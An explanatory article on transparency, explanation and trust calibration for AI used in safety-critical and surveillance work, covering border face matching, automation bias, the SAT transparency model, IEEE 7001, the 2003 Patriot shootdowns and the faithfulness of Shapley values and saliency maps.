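# Transparency and explanation requirements for AI in safety-critical work and surveillance, and how to measure users' trust

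## The basic ideas of trust, reliance and explanation

Pilots, clinicians, police officers and intelligence analysts now act on recommendations from AI systems in work that affects other people's safety or liberty. These end-users are accountable for their decisions, but they often cannot examine a recommendation before acting on it. For example, a border officer's screen may show a traveller's passport photograph beside a picture just taken by a camera, with the word "match" underneath. The officer has a few seconds to accept or reject the result. Accepting a false match lets an impostor through, while a false "no match" can leave an innocent traveller (the affected person) held in a side room.

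This scene raises the questions of what the officer must know about the system and its result to decide well, and how anyone can tell whether the system deserves the officer's trust.

Looking harder at the two faces is of limited help, because people often misjudge whether unfamiliar faces match. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that the average person gets 20 to 30% of such comparisons wrong in standard laboratory tests. Professionals are not clearly better. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), students presented valid or false photo-ID to 30 Australian passport officers, who had ten seconds to check each photograph. The officers accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the valid ones. The researchers had picked each false photograph from a small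 and varied group of students, so a real impostor with a well-chosen lookalike would probably be accepted more often.

### Why users cannot question a recommendation

Several things can keep a user from challenging a machine's result, and most workplaces have more than one of them:

- Lack of time: passport control may aim to process each passenger in 40 to 70 seconds, and comparing the faces is only part of the job.
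- A one-way display: the screen shows "match" and gives the officer no score, no reason and no means of asking for either.
- Secret data or methods: an intelligence analyst receives a threat rating from a model whose sources she has no clearance to see.
- Too many alerts: a nurse hears monitors sound all through a shift and stops walking over to check each one.
- No way to learn the truth afterwards: the impostor whom an officer waves through does not come back to report it.
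- Pressure from superiors: a supervisor wants a written reason for every rejected match and none for an accepted one.

A one-way display can leave out information that the system already has. Face-matching software computes a similarity score for two pictures and compares it with a threshold. In the research system that Hua and colleagues used, any score of 0.4 or more counted as a match, and the genuine pairs scored between 0.42 and 0.84. A display that showed only "match" would not distinguish a pair that barely passed from one that passed easily.

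The absence of feedback may explain why experience helps so little. The officers White and colleagues tested averaged more than eight years in the job, but length of service did not predict accuracy. The researchers note that passport officers rarely find out whether they were right, though they did not test that explanation directly. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) found a similar pattern among passport officers who reviewed lists of possible matches from face recognition software about 60 times a day. These officers did no better at the task than untrained students, who made errors on more than half of the lists.

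### Transparency and explanation

Transparency means that people who use, oversee or are affected by an AI system can get information about its purpose, data, performance, limits and current state. An example is a note on the officer's screen that the system makes more mistakes with photographs over eight years old. An explanation describes why a system produced a particular output, or how it generally produces outputs. For example, a coloured overlay could mark the parts of the face that most affected the score.

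A faithful explanation correctly describes what caused the model's output. A plausible explanation can fail to do this. Suppose a face-matching system shows an officer an overlay that marks the eyes, but the score was high because both pictures show the same heavy glasses. The overlay would reassure the officer but mislead her about the reason for the score, which is what she should check.

Definitions of transparency and explanation vary. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research for the US military, uses "transparency" for how well a user can understand and predict a system. It divides this into display transparency, a real-time view of what the system is doing, and explainability, which covers the reasons for a past action or recommendation. The report's committee believes that people under time pressure decide mainly from the display, and that explanations mostly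 improve their understanding for later occasions. This is expert judgement, not an experimental result. If it is right, an explanation that takes half a minute to read belongs in the officer's training or in a review after the shift.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation marked by uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition is widely used, and the agent can be a person or a machine. The question of trusting a machine arises only when something depends on its performance.

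Trust is the user's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is the system's actual capacity to do what the user depends on it for. Reliance is observable behaviour, whether the user follows the system's advice. Lee and See distinguish attitude from behaviour using a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time or users' confidence in their own skill can prevent trust in a machine from determining whether they rely on it.

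Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. An officer may think the face-matching software is poor and still stop everyone it flags because standing orders require it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) mentions that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust. A radiologist may think highly of a tool that detects tumours and still read every scan herself before she opens its result. A questionnaire would record low trust for the officer and high trust for the radiologist, but a record of who followed the system without checking would show that the officer relied on it more.

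An experiment with face pairs shows the same separation between stated trust and reliance. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated, on a seven-point scale, how certain they were that two photographs showed the same person. Some saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or a human. Volunteers expressed more distrust of human identification than of computers, yet the labels moved their ratings equally whichever source they were attributed to. The labels shifted how alike two faces had to look before a volunteer called them the same person by a full step on the scale, but did not make volunteers worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. The trust measure was crude, a single question answered "yes", "no" or "not sure", but anyone using it to predict reliance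 would have wrongly expected the computer and human labels to differ in influence.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its vocabulary for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. For single decisions, the matching terms are over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

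Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice that the automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control as the aircraft headed for a crash. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

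False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering the base rate, which is how often the thing to be detected occurs. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 travellers are on a watchlist, and a system flags 9 of those 10 but also flags 1% of everyone else. It will produce about 100 false alarms and 9 correct ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve is right. An officer who sees this pattern can reasonably learn to ignore alarms, but will eventually ignore a correct one.

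Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking, has the opposite effect. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe an American Airlines flight descending towards Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of a beacon's code into the flight computer and picked the first beacon on the list it returned. That beacon was behind them, near Bogotá, and the aircraft hit a mountain after turning towards it.

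A wrong verdict can also make a person's judgement less accurate than no verdict would. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiments (*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, 2018), people generally judged face pairs more accurately when the label read "unresolved" than when it gave the wrong answer.

Whether people misuse or disuse automated advice may depend on when they receive it. Dzindolet and colleagues report studies in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When students saw an automated detector's result before answering, they erred on 27% of the photographs where the detector was wrong and 13% of those where it was right. In other studies, students saw the result only after answering, and at the end they chose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or the detector's.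 Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. The comparison is suggestive at best, because judging a photograph with the detector's result in view differs from choosing whose answers will determine a reward, and some students in the first setting would have made the same mistakes unaided.

Parasuraman and Riley also call it "abuse" when designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on human performance. This term fits many of the obstacles at the checkpoint. The officer did not choose the display or the time allowed for each traveller, and explaining misuse only by the officer's state of mind leaves out those causes.

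Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because the user can tell the two apart. This ability matters most when the system is highly accurate, because, as Raees and Papangelis observe, people who simply comply with such a system will score well without relying on it appropriately. In the face-matching study by Hua and colleagues, participants averaged 65.3% correct alone and 78.9% with help from a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time. They would have scored higher by always following the system, but they would also have accepted all of its errors.

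### When trust matches the system

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the current conditions. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They also describe two properties of trust, resolution and specificity, that an average level of trust can hide.

Suppose face-matching software is right in 99% of cases by day and 80% at night, and an officer handles equal numbers of each. Over the year, the software is right 89.5% of the time. If the officer always expects it to be right 90% of the time, that estimate is close to the yearly average but wrong on every shift, 9 percentage points too low by day and 10 too high at night.

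Resolution is how strongly trust changes when capability changes. If the officer expects 91% by day and 89% at night, her trust has dropped by only two points while the system's performance has dropped by 19. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. An officer with high functional specificity trusts the software to compare two photographs without assuming that it is equally good at searching a watchlist of thousands. With high temporal specificity, her trust depends on how the system is working tonight, with rain on the camera, and not just on its record over the past year.

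These ideas don't imply that people should be suspicious of automation in general. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

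The night shift is also a problem of robustness, which is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs or conditions differ from those it was built and tested on. Users need evidence about the system to judge its robustness. Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Besides analyzing this information, people base their trust on feelings and on a system's resemblance to things they already trust. The National Academies committee gives the example of a system that gains the standing of a pilot by talking like one, regardless of the content of its explanation.

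Comfort is ease with a system that comes from familiarity, a pleasant interface or fluent explanations rather than from evidence of its reliability. It can produce the right level of trust by luck. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, report a stricter condition from earlier research, that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If an officer trusts good software because its screen looks professional, her trust is unwarranted. If an update makes the matching worse but leaves the screen unchanged, nothing will prompt her to trust the software less.

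Benk and Sokol doubt that calibration suits every decision to which researchers now apply it. Calibration presupposes that someone can establish which outputs were correct, and that the goals and options are settled in advance. They call problems that meet these conditions small-world problems. One example is whether two photographs show the same person, even if the officer comparing them never learns the answer. Large-world problems don't meet these conditions. A patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one may not know what she wants until she has talked it over, and the system's advice may change what she wants. There may be no correct answer against which anyone could calibrate her trust. Benk and Sokol's argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

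## What a user needs to know about a recommendation

The word "match" on a border officer's screen gives a conclusion without the reasons for it. Designers could add far more information than an officer can read in ten seconds. A practical way to choose what to show is to ask which decision each item could change.

### Six items and the decisions they support

The officer first needs to see what the system observed, here the two pictures that the software compared. They help her decide whether to ask for a better photograph. If a scarf covered the traveller's chin, for example, a new photograph may settle the matter in a few seconds. The National Academies committee cites researchers who recommend showing such raw data because it helps users understand a system's limits and biases. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a robot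 that locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take manual control if something has compromised the sensors.

The screen should also state what the system concluded, without claiming more than the software established. "Match" means only that a similarity score reached a threshold, not that the passport is genuine or that the traveller may enter the country. The officer needs precise wording to know which checks she still has to make.

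Users need to know how certain a conclusion is so they can decide how much to check it. The National Academies committee uses a model by Endsley and Jones that separates four kinds of uncertainty. The data may be missing, noisy or out of date. The algorithm may misclassify good data. A forecast of what happens next may be wrong, and the chosen action may not have the desired result. A clinician can be sure of a diagnosis and still doubt how the disease will develop or whether the drug will help.

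At a face recognition checkpoint, a single percentage would not show whether the doubt comes from a blurred picture, which calls for a new photograph, or from a borderline similarity score, which calls for a closer look at the faces. A similarity score is not a probability, so a score of 0.43 does not mean a 43% chance that the pictures show the same person. The chance that a match is right also depends on how common impostors are.

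When a system has chosen among several options, the user needs to know which ones it rejected. Suppose a watchlist search returns one name with a score of 0.61, and the runner-up scored 0.60. The officer should compare the traveller with both people, but a screen that shows only the top match gives her no reason to. *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017) turns research findings into design requirements for military systems. It calls for automation that generates several distinct options and lets people compare them quickly. Users should also be able to enter facts that the algorithm did not take into account, such as a commander's knowledge of how fast the troops can move.

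The officer should use the result only if the case lies within the system's tested range. Suppose the developers tested the software only on adults, and the traveller is a nine-year-old girl whose passport photograph shows her at five. The software will still produce a score, and the officer will not be able to tell from the score that it is less reliable than usual. McDermott and colleagues address this problem with a requirement that users learn when they can rely on the automation, when they must supervise it more closely, and when its performance is unacceptable.

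The officer also needs to know what happens if she does nothing. If the gate opens by itself after ten seconds, waiting has the same effect as accepting the match. If the gate stays shut, she can take another look, but the queue will get longer.

### NIST's principles and knowledge limits

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the limits of a system's competence as part of explaining it. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues set out these principles:

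- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output, which makes it a faithful explanation.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers built it for, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output.

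Knowledge limits is the only one of the four principles that can require a system to give no answer. The NIST researchers illustrate it with a program that identifies bird species. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the program should report that it found no bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurred, the program should report that it cannot identify the species. Face-matching software would need the same two safeguards, for pictures it wasn't designed to handle and for pictures too poor to compare.

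The apple is an easy case because it looks nothing like a bird. The nine-year-old's photograph is harder because it is a clear picture of a face and may receive a high confidence score. A low-confidence warning will miss any input that the software handles badly but scores highly. The National Academies committee asks for research on how systems can detect that they are near the limits of their performance. Until they can, designers can use simpler checks that don't depend on the model's confidence. The traveller's age, the date of the passport photograph and the light level at the camera are all available before the comparison starts, and each can trigger a warning.

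### The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, organised much of this information into a model for the US Army Research Laboratory. They started from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how people keep track of a changing environment. A pilot perceives three enemy aircraft, comprehends what their formation suggests about their aims, and projects where they will go next. The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model asks what an interface must show for someone to follow an AI system, or "agent", in the same way. It has three levels:

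- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. The officer's screen might show the two pictures, the word "match" and a notice that the gate is about to open.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the proposal and the constraints on it. The screen might add that the score was 0.43 against a threshold of 0.40, and that a scarf hid part of the face.
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes, their likelihood and the uncertainty about them. The screen might add how often matches with such a low score have proved wrong, and when the gate will open unless the officer stops it.

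The six items fit roughly into these levels. Observations and conclusions belong mainly to level 1, and the reasons for rejecting an alternative to level 2. Certainty and the result of inaction belong to level 3, which also covers limitations such as the likelihood of error and past performance. A warning about the tested range would fit level 3 too, but it is not a separate requirement in the model.

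In Endsley's theory, awareness builds up from perception to projection. Chen and colleagues instead treat their three levels as separate aspects of transparency, and don't think every situation needs all of them. They suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. That would leave out the reasoning, which is what most people mean by an explanation. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this suggestion.

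The model is meant to produce appropriate reliance. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an interface that shows an agent is unreliable should make people trust the agent less.

### An experiment with unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in an experiment published in 2016. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of research that used the model, the participants were college students who played the operator of a group of unmanned vehicles defending a base. For each mission, an agent proposed two plans and recommended Plan A, which was not always the better one. The participant either accepted Plan A or switched to Plan B. To choose well, participants had to weigh the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, along with intelligence messages that had arrived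 beforehand.

The researchers compared three displays. The basic one showed only the plans, and the second added the agent's reasoning in a text box and a pie chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty by making wedges and vehicle icons transparent and adding statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara reports the results below, except for the basic display's figures, which are calculated by subtracting the gains she gives.

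| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would score 100% in the middle column and 0% in the last. A rough measure of how well participants told good advice from bad is therefore the share of right recommendations they accepted minus the share of wrong ones they accepted. This difference rises from 31 percentage points with the basic display to 54 with reasoning and 70 with both reasoning and uncertainty.

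Showing the reasoning helped participants both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding uncertainty information barely changed how often they accepted good plans, but it raised the rejection rate for bad ones by 14 points. This supports giving the officer some sign of doubt when a match is weak. It gives less support to the rest of level 3, because the fullest display mainly added uncertainty information and little about predicted outcomes.

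Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays and did not report a higher workload. However, the displayed information about the agent's reasoning and uncertainty was always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. The uncertainty shown by an officer's software may be wrong, and the experiment did not test how people would cope with that.

### What more information costs

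Every item added to an interface takes time to read and draws attention from something else. Chen and colleagues themselves expect an operator's workload to rise as the interface shows more, but they think software can offset some of the increase by doing calculations for the operator.

Later experiments partly support this objection. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the unmanned-vehicle study with a slightly different interface, participants again performed best with the fullest display but took longer to respond. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a similar interface, found that participants seemed to consider the display less usable when it showed uncertainty, even though they performed better. A designer who relied on users' ratings might therefore remove information that helps users perform well.

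Extra detail can also make decisions worse. In a study by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles through a simulated environment while doing several other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a new route. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a brief reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw both the reason and how long ago the information had arrived.

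The brief reason improved route choices and made participants less likely to accept bad recommendations, without increasing perceived workload. Adding the age of the information cancelled the benefit. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* attributes this to ambiguity. For example, an hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog has since cleared or thickened. Participants also reported more trust with the displays that led to worse performance.

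Even the brief reason did not always help. In a second experiment, where participants also had information about both the original and the proposed route, the agent's reasons seemed to harm people who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

These results are evidence against adding information in bulk. They don't support showing only a verdict, though, because a reason of a few words improved decisions in the first convoy experiment. Designers can also limit how much users have to read by showing some items only when they matter. For example, a system can display a warning when a traveller's photograph is outside the tested range and display nothing about the range for the many travellers whose photographs are within it. The National Academies committee considers it an open question whether information works best when it is always visible, appears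 in sequence or is shown on request.

### What fits into seconds, minutes and days

The committee distinguishes display transparency, which is for use in real time, from explanation, which needs spare time. This distinction helps determine when each item should reach the user. Users can have time for an explanation before they decide if the system has recommended a course of action and nobody has to act on it yet.

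The same item may need to take a different form depending on how much time the user has. The officer can study the evidence behind a range warning in a test report during training, but at the gate has time only for the warning itself. The table shows how this applies to a face match.

| Time available | What the user can take in | Example for a face match |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Conclusion, a simple sign of certainty, any range warning, and the result of doing nothing | "Weak match. Old photograph. Gate stays closed." |
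| Minutes | Source data, main reasons, and close alternatives | A second officer compares the top two watchlist candidates |
| Days | Test results, known failures, past errors, and changes to the system | Training on how the software performs with children's photographs |

Researchers disagree about how much belongs in the first row. Some argue that real-time displays matter more when systems keep learning, because an operator's training soon goes out of date. Others think that people in demanding military work have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI system, so transparency has to come before the mission, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in a review. Both arguments apply to the checkpoint. Training can prepare the officer for the system's known weakness with old photographs, but she can only learn that rain is on the camera while she is working.

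Users also need to know when an update has changed the software. The committee notes that developers can change a system remotely with little notice to its operators. An officer who learned last year that the software performed poorly on old photographs may now be compensating for a weakness that no longer exists, or be unaware of a new one. A short notice at the start of her shift would inform her of the changes without delaying travellers.

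Secrecy can keep users from seeing items in every row of the table, and the committee reports that researchers do not yet know how this affects them.

### How needs differ by role

The officer, her supervisor, the software's developer, a safety assessor, an accident investigator and the traveller each need different information about the same match. IEEE, the engineering body, based its transparency standard for autonomous systems on such differences. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which covers software such as face recognition as well as robots. The draft requires the information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to the person receiving it.

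The standard lists five groups who need transparency: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The draft has a scale for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Winfield and colleagues give simplified definitions of the levels for robots, and the table condenses these for two of the groups.

| Level | End-users | Accident investigators |
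|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
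| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

A system that meets level 4 for investigators also meets the levels below it, but a designer can give users the interactive guide without the printed manual. A higher level isn't necessarily more useful to users in the moment. The officer has no time to ask "why did you just do that?" while a traveller waits, but she could use the answer in a review after her shift. The investigator depends on a log that someone set up before the accident, because without it the evidence may no longer exist.

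Safety assessors need evidence of how the developers tested the system. At higher levels, this evidence can include source code and enough material to repeat the tests. Lawyers use what the other groups receive and records of how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

The draft standard suits the traveller less well. Its lowest levels for the public require a system to identify itself as a machine and to provide information about the data it collects. A sign at the checkpoint could meet both requirements without telling a traveller why the software rejected her photograph.

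IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the final standard, IEEE 7001-2021, keeps the five groups and sets five levels for each. IEEE (2022) published it in March 2022. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for one group, so a robot with a user manual but no accident log could qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to claim compliance without further detail, and want developers to state the level for each group. Their example specification for a hospital cleaning robot also gives the designers' reasons for leaving out higher levels. A buyer of face-matching software could ask the developer for the same levels and reasons.

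The standard has no separate group for supervisors or developers. A supervisor needs to see patterns across many cases, such as how often officers override the software and how often it fails at night. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), a literature review from the German Aerospace Center, contains evidence on developers. Its abstract puts the number of articles examined at 236, but its methods section lists 521 initial records, 109 assessed in detail and 48 analyzed.

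Theis and colleagues found that developers want to know about a model's data and internal operations, while end-users mainly want to know why it produced a particular result. Domain experts such as air traffic controllers and doctors also want to know why, but in the terms of their profession. A doctor, for example, may ask whether a result holds for a certain group of patients. The review also suggests that people understand explanations best as contrasts, which is another reason to show a close runner-up.

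One study in the review found that developers, engineers and expert users of autonomous ships wanted information about the models and training data. Operators and crew wanted to know the ship's current state, what it would do next, and when they should intervene. Passengers wanted confirmation that the ship could detect other objects and avoid hitting them.

According to the review, people with experience in a field sometimes become less confident and less accurate when they receive causal information, so giving more reasons does not always help. Theis and colleagues also advise giving information at quiet moments in safety-critical work.

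Part of the review covers what makes people accept an AI system, which is different from what helps them decide well. For example, people are more likely to accept a system if they learn that friends or colleagues trust it. Knowing this might make an officer more comfortable with the software, but it would not help her spot a false match.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missiles twice destroyed friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The Tornado case is especially useful here because the British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004.

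The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The symbol showed the crew the computer's conclusion but not how weak its basis was. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado from its flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The lack of a reply to the identification queries was also ambiguous. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two query modes. The crew also lacked a wider picture of the air traffic because much of their communications equipment had not yet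 arrived.

Several of the six items could have helped. A sign of low certainty, or a note that a friendly aircraft could produce the same flight path, would have given the crew a reason to hesitate. A range warning could have alerted them that the criteria did not reflect the threat in Iraq. A notice that one set of codes was missing would have made the lack of a reply weaker evidence that the aircraft was hostile. The result of waiting was perhaps the most important item, since the board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known this, and waiting would have been a grave risk if the missile had been real.

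This is hindsight, because nobody has tested whether a better display would have changed what happened in that minute. A fuller display would also have had to counteract the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and focused more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the Patriot system's operation was largely automatic. It called for more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

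## How explanations are produced and whether they describe the model

When a border officer sees an overlay marking the eyes as the reason for a high match score, the overlay usually comes from a different calculation than the one that compared the faces, so it can be wrong even when the match is right. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but checking whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its result, requires changing the picture or the model and seeing how the result changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that there can be no fixed set of correct explanations to check against, because an explanation that is faithful to one model may be false for another that reached the same decision.

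### Feature attribution

Feature attribution starts from one input and the model's score for it. It returns a number for each feature, showing how much that feature raised or lowered the score. Many tools base these numbers on the Shapley value from game theory. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes it as a way to divide value among the players of a cooperative game, with the features as players. The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

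$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's score when it has only the features in *S*. The term in square brackets is how much feature *i* adds to the score of *S*. The fraction weights the groups so that the total is the feature's average contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

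Suppose a face-matching system uses two features, the eyes and a pair of heavy glasses, and reports a match when its score is 0.40 or above. The score is 0.10 with both features covered, 0.20 with only the eyes visible, 0.34 with only the glasses visible, and 0.50 with both visible.

- The eyes add 0.10 if they come first and 0.16 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.13.
- The glasses add 0.24 if they come first and 0.30 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.27.

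The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between the full score and the score with both features covered. The glasses contributed about twice as much as the eyes, so the officer has a good reason to ask the traveller to take the glasses off.

A designer could represent "without the glasses" by replacing them with a grey patch, a blur or part of an average face, and each choice may produce different scores. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as features are added, because 20 features form more than a million groups. Tools such as SHAP therefore approximate the values. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) cites experiments that suggest little or no correlation between SHAP's results and the exact values.

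Even exact Shapley values can mislead. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that they can give weight to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and no weight to a relevant one. For example, suppose a gate opens unless both the passport's chip fails and the traveller needs a visa. If the chip works, the gate opens whether or not she needs a visa. But if all four combinations are equally common, the Shapley values for a traveller with a working chip who needs a visa are +0.375 for the chip and −0.125 for the visa. The visa's value is negative because needing one lowers the chance of the gate opening when the state of the chip is unknown, even though it had no effect on this traveller's result.

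### Heat maps on images

A heat map applies the same idea to pictures, colouring the regions that most affected the score. The simplest method calculates the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, a variant, discards negative values as it works back through the network.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change too. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation and a GradCAM variant based on it produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomized.

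In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Some explanation methods still produced plausible heat maps for these networks. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, and its output looked very similar to some of the heat maps. A heat map that neatly outlines a traveller's face may therefore reveal nothing about the software.

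The results of these tests depend partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. A method may therefore fail on ordinary photographs partly because they contain only one thing worth highlighting. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to an image model designed to be readable patch by patch, and the maps changed greatly, which counts as a pass. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model, and the map can still be wrong.

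A deletion test checks a map's content more directly. The tester erases the pixels that the map ranks highest, runs the model again, and compares the fall in the score with the fall after erasing random pixels. If the glasses produced the match, covering them should lower the score sharply. However, a face with a grey block across it is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is strange. The test can also miss a feature that matters. If the glasses and a scar were each enough for a match, erasing either one would change little.

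Even a faithful saliency map doesn't show how the model used the region it marks. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same.

### Similar cases and counterfactuals

A system can also explain a result by showing past cases that it treats as similar, along with their outcomes. A clinician might see three earlier scans and the diagnoses that biopsies later confirmed. But the user cannot always tell why the cases were matched, and the model may match two scans because the same machine produced them. The method also needs cases with known outcomes, which border posts rarely have.

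A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. The explanation might be that a pressure of 110 would have produced a low-risk rating. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering 110.

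A counterfactual that passes this check is true, but it describes only one alternative. Losing weight or being five years younger might also have changed the rating. Rudin adds that the change the model counts as smallest may not be the easiest for the person to make. One loan applicant might find it easier to pay off $1,000 of debt, while another might find it easier to change jobs.

### Models that people can read directly

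Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read the whole calculation. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, using three rules. It predicts an arrest if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this model was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that draws on more than 130 factors. A judge who thinks it wrong to hold a defendant's age against him can see that the simpler model does so. COMPAS's long list of factors also creates more chances for error. If each of 130 entries independently had a 1% chance of a typing mistake, about 73% of forms would contain at least one.

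Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use readable models like this one rather than black boxes with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, but one that doesn't is wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that predicts the black box's outputs well can give false reasons. For example, age and criminal history are correlated with race in the arrest data, so a simple substitute model could use race to reproduce many of a tool's predictions, even if the tool never used race.

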